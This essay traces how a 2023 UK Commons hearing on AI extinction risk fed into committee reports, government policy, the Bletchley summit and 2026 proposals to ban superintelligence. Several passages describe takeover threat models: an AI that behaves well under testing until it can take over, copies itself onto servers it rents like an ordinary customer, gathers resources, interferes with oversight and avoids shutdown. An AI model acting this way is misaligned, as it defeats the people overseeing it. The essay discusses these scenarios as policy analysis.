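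Cherwell covered a wider range of topics than most. It reported Osborne's use of the term "bionic duckweed", which means putting off a problem because some future invention will solve it. The term comes from the argument that nobody needs to electrify transport today because scientists will one day engineer a fast-growing weed to use as fuel. Osborne thought people were using AI as the same sort of excuse.

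### The critics

Little criticism of the testimony was published. McAdam called the warning "Scary stuff" but pointed out that there was no proof of the threat, which was "no more than a frightening theory". The criticism was fair, since Cohen had given MPs an argument but no observed case.

The longest attack came from Andrew Orlowski, a Telegraph columnist, who criticised the MP Katherine Fletcher in the online magazine spiked. On 22 February Fletcher had asked witnesses from Microsoft, Google and BT about "long-term planning algorithms", a phrase that closely follows Cohen's. She imagined one that decided to remove all the cows from the planet, or all the humans, and asked whether anyone would be able to stop it. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, Hugh Milward of Microsoft replied that he didn't know what a long-term planning algorithm was.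 Adrian Joseph of BT said he wasn't aware of his company building any. Jen Gennai of Google was less worried than Fletcher because people set an AI's objective, then test and monitor it. Her answer doesn't fully address Cohen's argument, in which people do all of that and the system behaves well until it can take over.

Orlowski (2023), in *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, thought the three witnesses had every reason to look stunned. He wrote that no AI in use was remotely capable of long-term planning, and that nobody had to act on what a machine told them. He also argued that AI models could not spread between servers as computer viruses do, because they were so large that any operator would notice one arriving and turn it off.

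His claim about planning was reasonable in March 2023 but is now out of date, as companies have trained models to carry out longer and longer jobs. The point about size is the better objection, because it bears directly on Cohen's suggestion that an AI might copy itself to a machine nobody knew about. It isn't conclusive, though, since an operator would probably notice a huge program that appeared without permission, but might not question one that had rented the server like any other customer.

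Orlowski did mention Osborne and Cohen, but as cautious about what AI can do. He cited Osborne on the puzzles that a child can solve and AI can't, and Cohen on the lack of examples of AI replacing people. (The words he quoted as Cohen's came from Metcalfe's question.) He did not report that both men had warned of extinction, or that Cohen was the first to raise long-term planning with the committee.

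Orlowski returned to the subject on 28 December in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023). He compared speculation about killer AI to "QAnon for posh people" and blamed money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But who funds a belief has little to do with whether it is true. He also mocked Fletcher for imagining a machine that could find new ways to replicate itself but could not survive losing its mains supply. There is no contradiction in that, since a program with copies on thousands of machines can lose any one of them. Orlowski did not name Osborne or Cohen this time, and neither appears to have replied to him in print or publicly asked any newspaper for a correction.

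## What the evidence changed in UK policy debate

The clearest trace of the hearing in a policy document is in the interim report that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 31 August 2023. The MPs set out twelve challenges in governing AI, the last of which they called "The Existential challenge". They gave it six of the report's 124 paragraphs and cited Osborne and Cohen in two of those.

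Paragraph 85 gives Osborne's view (Q45) that the bleak predictions could come true and that the world's rules on nuclear weapons were a possible model. Paragraph 86 quotes Cohen's answer about the button on Mars (Q44). The MPs then added, citing a Vox article, that countries would find it very hard to reach a shared understanding of the risks and set up inspections like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

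Neither paragraph draws on Q28, where Cohen said that AI could kill everyone. Someone who read only this part of the report would learn that two Oxford researchers took the danger seriously and hoped for an international agreement, but not why an AI might kill people or which algorithms Cohen wanted to regulate.

In paragraph 85, the MPs also muddled the dates slightly by presenting Osborne's January 2023 answer as a comment on warnings that researchers and developers made that May. By the time the committee wrote its report, AI extinction risk had become a public controversy, and the MPs used the January evidence to illustrate it.

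### What the MPs did not accept

The MPs' passage on existential risk opens with Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford rather than Osborne and Cohen. Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times in April that "God-like AI" could make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Clifford, who advised the government on AI, had said in June that models two years away could "kill many humans, not all humans". By August Hogarth was running the government's taskforce on advanced AI, so the MPs would almost certainly have had to discuss extinction even without Osborne and Cohen's evidence. The MPs also quoted sceptics, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, who thought the focus on human-level AI was crowding out every other discussion.

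Elsewhere in the report, the committee rejected part of Cohen's case without mentioning him. In paragraph 16, it told readers not to think of AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". The MPs described AI as a tool that people instruct and whose output they then use. Cohen's argument doesn't require a sentient machine, but it does require one that chooses its own actions.

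The MPs were also "unconvinced" that anyone could deliver a pause in developing some kinds of AI. They noted that companies with a lead sometimes ask for regulation to protect themselves from newcomers. That was a fair reason to be wary of the companies, but it didn't apply to Cohen, who was a doctoral student.

The committee asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament. At a minimum, this would have required existing regulators to pay due regard to the principles in the government's AI white paper, such as fairness and transparency. The white paper proposed regulating uses of AI and not the technology itself, the opposite of what Cohen had asked for. The committee's bill might have changed how a bank used AI to assess loans, but this duty would not have stopped a company from building a long-term planning agent.

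Greg Clark, chair of the committee that had heard Cohen's warning, said that none of the twelve challenges took priority and that they "all have to be addressed together", according to The Independent. Two months later, in November 2023, he seemed worried that the government was paying too much attention to existential risk. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), issued as the government's AI safety summit closed, he called it "just one of the 12" and asked ministers to prioritise current problems such as bias and faked speech.

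### The government's reply and the final report

The government replied on 16 November 2023. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Governance of AI Report*, it agreed with all twelve challenges, including the existential one, but said it did not want to rush to legislate. It wanted to learn more about the risks first, and pointed to the summit and its new AI Safety Institute as ways to do that. It also planned a central team to monitor AI risks, according to another law firm's summary, Bristows' *AI Governance Update*. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's bills for the session, had not included one on AI. In December Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, confirmed to the MPs that none would follow that session, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

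The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, shortly before a general election. The report returned to existential risk in seven paragraphs, this time without naming Osborne or Cohen. The MPs thought that the government's description of the risk in its white paper, "high impact but low probability", "appears to be accurate". They did not estimate the probability, and a few lines earlier had quoted a scientific report that found no expert consensus on how likely such outcomes were. They advised that regulators should concentrate on present harms and leave existential risk mainly to the national security agencies, with help from the AI Safety Institute.

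Cohen's reasoning appeared in the final report, but the MPs took it from other sources. They cited Stuart Russell, who wanted a treaty requiring developers to build in an off-switch. They also quoted the scientific report on AI agents that might "seek power" by gathering resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding being switched off, because this would help them achieve their goals. Cohen had told the committee something close to that 16 months earlier. Russell was also one of Cohen's co-authors on the April 2024 article in *Science*, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the MPs remembered the hearing.

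The committee had moved further from the witnesses on remedies. It was unconvinced that a global regime for governing AI was "either realistic or desirable", whereas Osborne had hoped for something like the rules on nuclear weapons. It also recommended that regulators accept that some models are unexplainable and concentrate on testing their outputs. Cohen had proposed inspecting how developers train a model because he thought tests could not rule out a catastrophe. The MPs came closest to his approach when they asked the government to say what would trigger new legislation and suggested the computing power used in training as one possible measure.

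### What else happened in 2023

The government shifted its emphasis towards safety during 2023, after publishing its white paper on 29 March. Viscount Camrose, a minister, later acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that the white paper had, at least in tone, "stressed innovation perhaps at the expense of safety", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He said that much of the government's effort since then had gone into the taskforce, the institute and the summit.

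Two events between the select committee hearing and the white paper's publication reached far more people than the hearing did. On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Just over a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Both events probably came too late to change the white paper much, since governments draft such documents over many months.

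The white paper is the best early test of whether the hearing affected ministers. Published nine weeks after Osborne and Cohen gave evidence, it discussed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most things) only to call it improbable. Nine weeks may have been too short to change the draft substantially, but ministers could at least have altered a sentence if the warning had alarmed them.

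In April the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include GPT-4. The announcement mentioned safe AI, but the money was for computing infrastructure and for trying out AI in public services, "to create opportunities for domestic innovation". Eight weeks later, on 18 June, the government appointed Hogarth as chair and described the taskforce's purpose quite differently, as researching AI safety and helping to develop international "guardrails".

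During those eight weeks, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later, on 7 June, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Officials had probably begun work on it before the statement appeared, since eight days is very little time to plan a summit. Even so, the summit is much easier to connect with those company heads than with the January hearing.

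The committee's report cannot have prompted the summit, because the MPs published it 12 weeks after Sunak's announcement. If the hearing influenced his decision, it must have done so less formally, such as through an adviser reading about it in the Telegraph or an MP mentioning it to a minister.

Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as the Prime Minister's representative, explained the decision to the committee on 8 November, a week after the event. Six of the MPs who had questioned Osborne and Cohen were there. Clifford said that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models they would release in 2024. He said the summit had to happen quickly because more investment generally made models more capable, but not even their makers could predict exactly what they would be able to do. He did not mention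 the January hearing in his explanation.

He divided AI safety into the problem of who could get access to dangerous capabilities, for example to plan a biological attack, and the problem of whether an AI system's actions matched what its user intended. The second is closer to Cohen's concern, though Cohen was talking about an AI that escapes control altogether.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park. Clifford told the MPs that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. They had also commissioned a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who later wrote the *Science* article with Cohen and Russell. Nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. A week after the summit, a minister told Parliament that the government could not dismiss the "countless experts"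 who warned of "humans losing control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Those experts would include Osborne and Cohen, but also the many researchers who had signed the statement in May.

The AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, planned to test whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful AI. Cohen had raised the danger of models copying themselves, but he doubted that tests would reveal it. Following his policy would have meant regulating training methods, and Britain had no law that did this.

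Ministers may still have given the hearing some weight, and a speech or internal memo crediting it would be good evidence that they did. Without one, the order of events suggests that GPT-4, the companies' own warnings and the advisers the government had already hired were more likely to have influenced them. The hearing's effect is easier to see inside the committee, where within a month Katherine Fletcher was asking technology companies about long-term planning algorithms.

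### The debate since the 2024 election

The committee had asked ministers to "stand ready" to legislate if voluntary commitments failed. After Labour won the election, its government went further. In January 2025 it agreed that the country needed a law on AI and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

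The interim report had warned that if ministers missed the 2023–24 session, a new AI law was unlikely before late 2025. There was still no such law in September 2026, when Parliament's joint committee on human rights was asking for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of statutory oversight (*UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, The News International, 2026). A month later the government had yet to agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

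MPs and peers continued to discuss the subject. The Commons held a debate on AI safety in December 2025, though part of it was about AI's benefits. One speaker praised AI's potential to speed up visas and catch fraud, according to the record published by Westminster Brief, a parliamentary monitoring site. In another Commons exchange published there, an MP compared existential risk from AI with nuclear and biological threats and cited scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, had just described the government's approach as building expertise at the renamed AI Security Institute, developing an industry to check AI systems, and regulating AI where people use it.

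By then politicians could cite much more authoritative sources than a professor and his student. A peer who asked about superintelligence quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on autonomous systems that might evade human control, and the AI Security Institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief has the exchange). In February 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, confirmed in a written answer that the government's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The House of Lords Library noted in a briefing that experts still disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a serious risk. The institute had found in December 2025 that some of the abilities an AI would need to escape control were improving, but that finding doesn't show how fast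 they will improve or whether an AI would use them.

### Banning superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

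Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help, so his was mainly a way to put pressure on ministers.

Sobel's bill resembles Cohen's proposal in that both would stop developers from building certain systems, however useful, and both depend on other countries joining in. But the bill applies to superintelligence, which is a level of ability, while Cohen's rule starts with how a system works. An extremely capable model that only predicted the weather would fall outside Cohen's ban, but a broad enough definition of superintelligence might cover it. A long-term planning agent might fall within Cohen's ban well before anyone agreed that it was superintelligent. Cohen's rule would be easier to enforce in one respect, because an inspector can check a training method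 before a system is built, whereas its abilities may be clear only afterwards.

The government's language was becoming stronger. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan, who by then attended cabinet as AI minister, promised machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge" (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He also said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but it had said something similar in 2025.

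On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) led with his fear that AI would outpace people's ability to control it. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. In 2023 the science committee had told readers not to think of AI as capable of self-improvement, but the Prime Minister now called it a "dangerous tipping point". He based this on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

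Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and notice when it goes wrong; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

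Osborne would recognise the attempt to get rival countries to agree on a shared danger, and Cohen had told the MPs that his plan depended on such agreement. But none of the four guardrails bans anyone from building anything. Burnham's first guardrail requires that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in", which Cohen had told Metcalfe might be impossible with a sufficiently capable AI.
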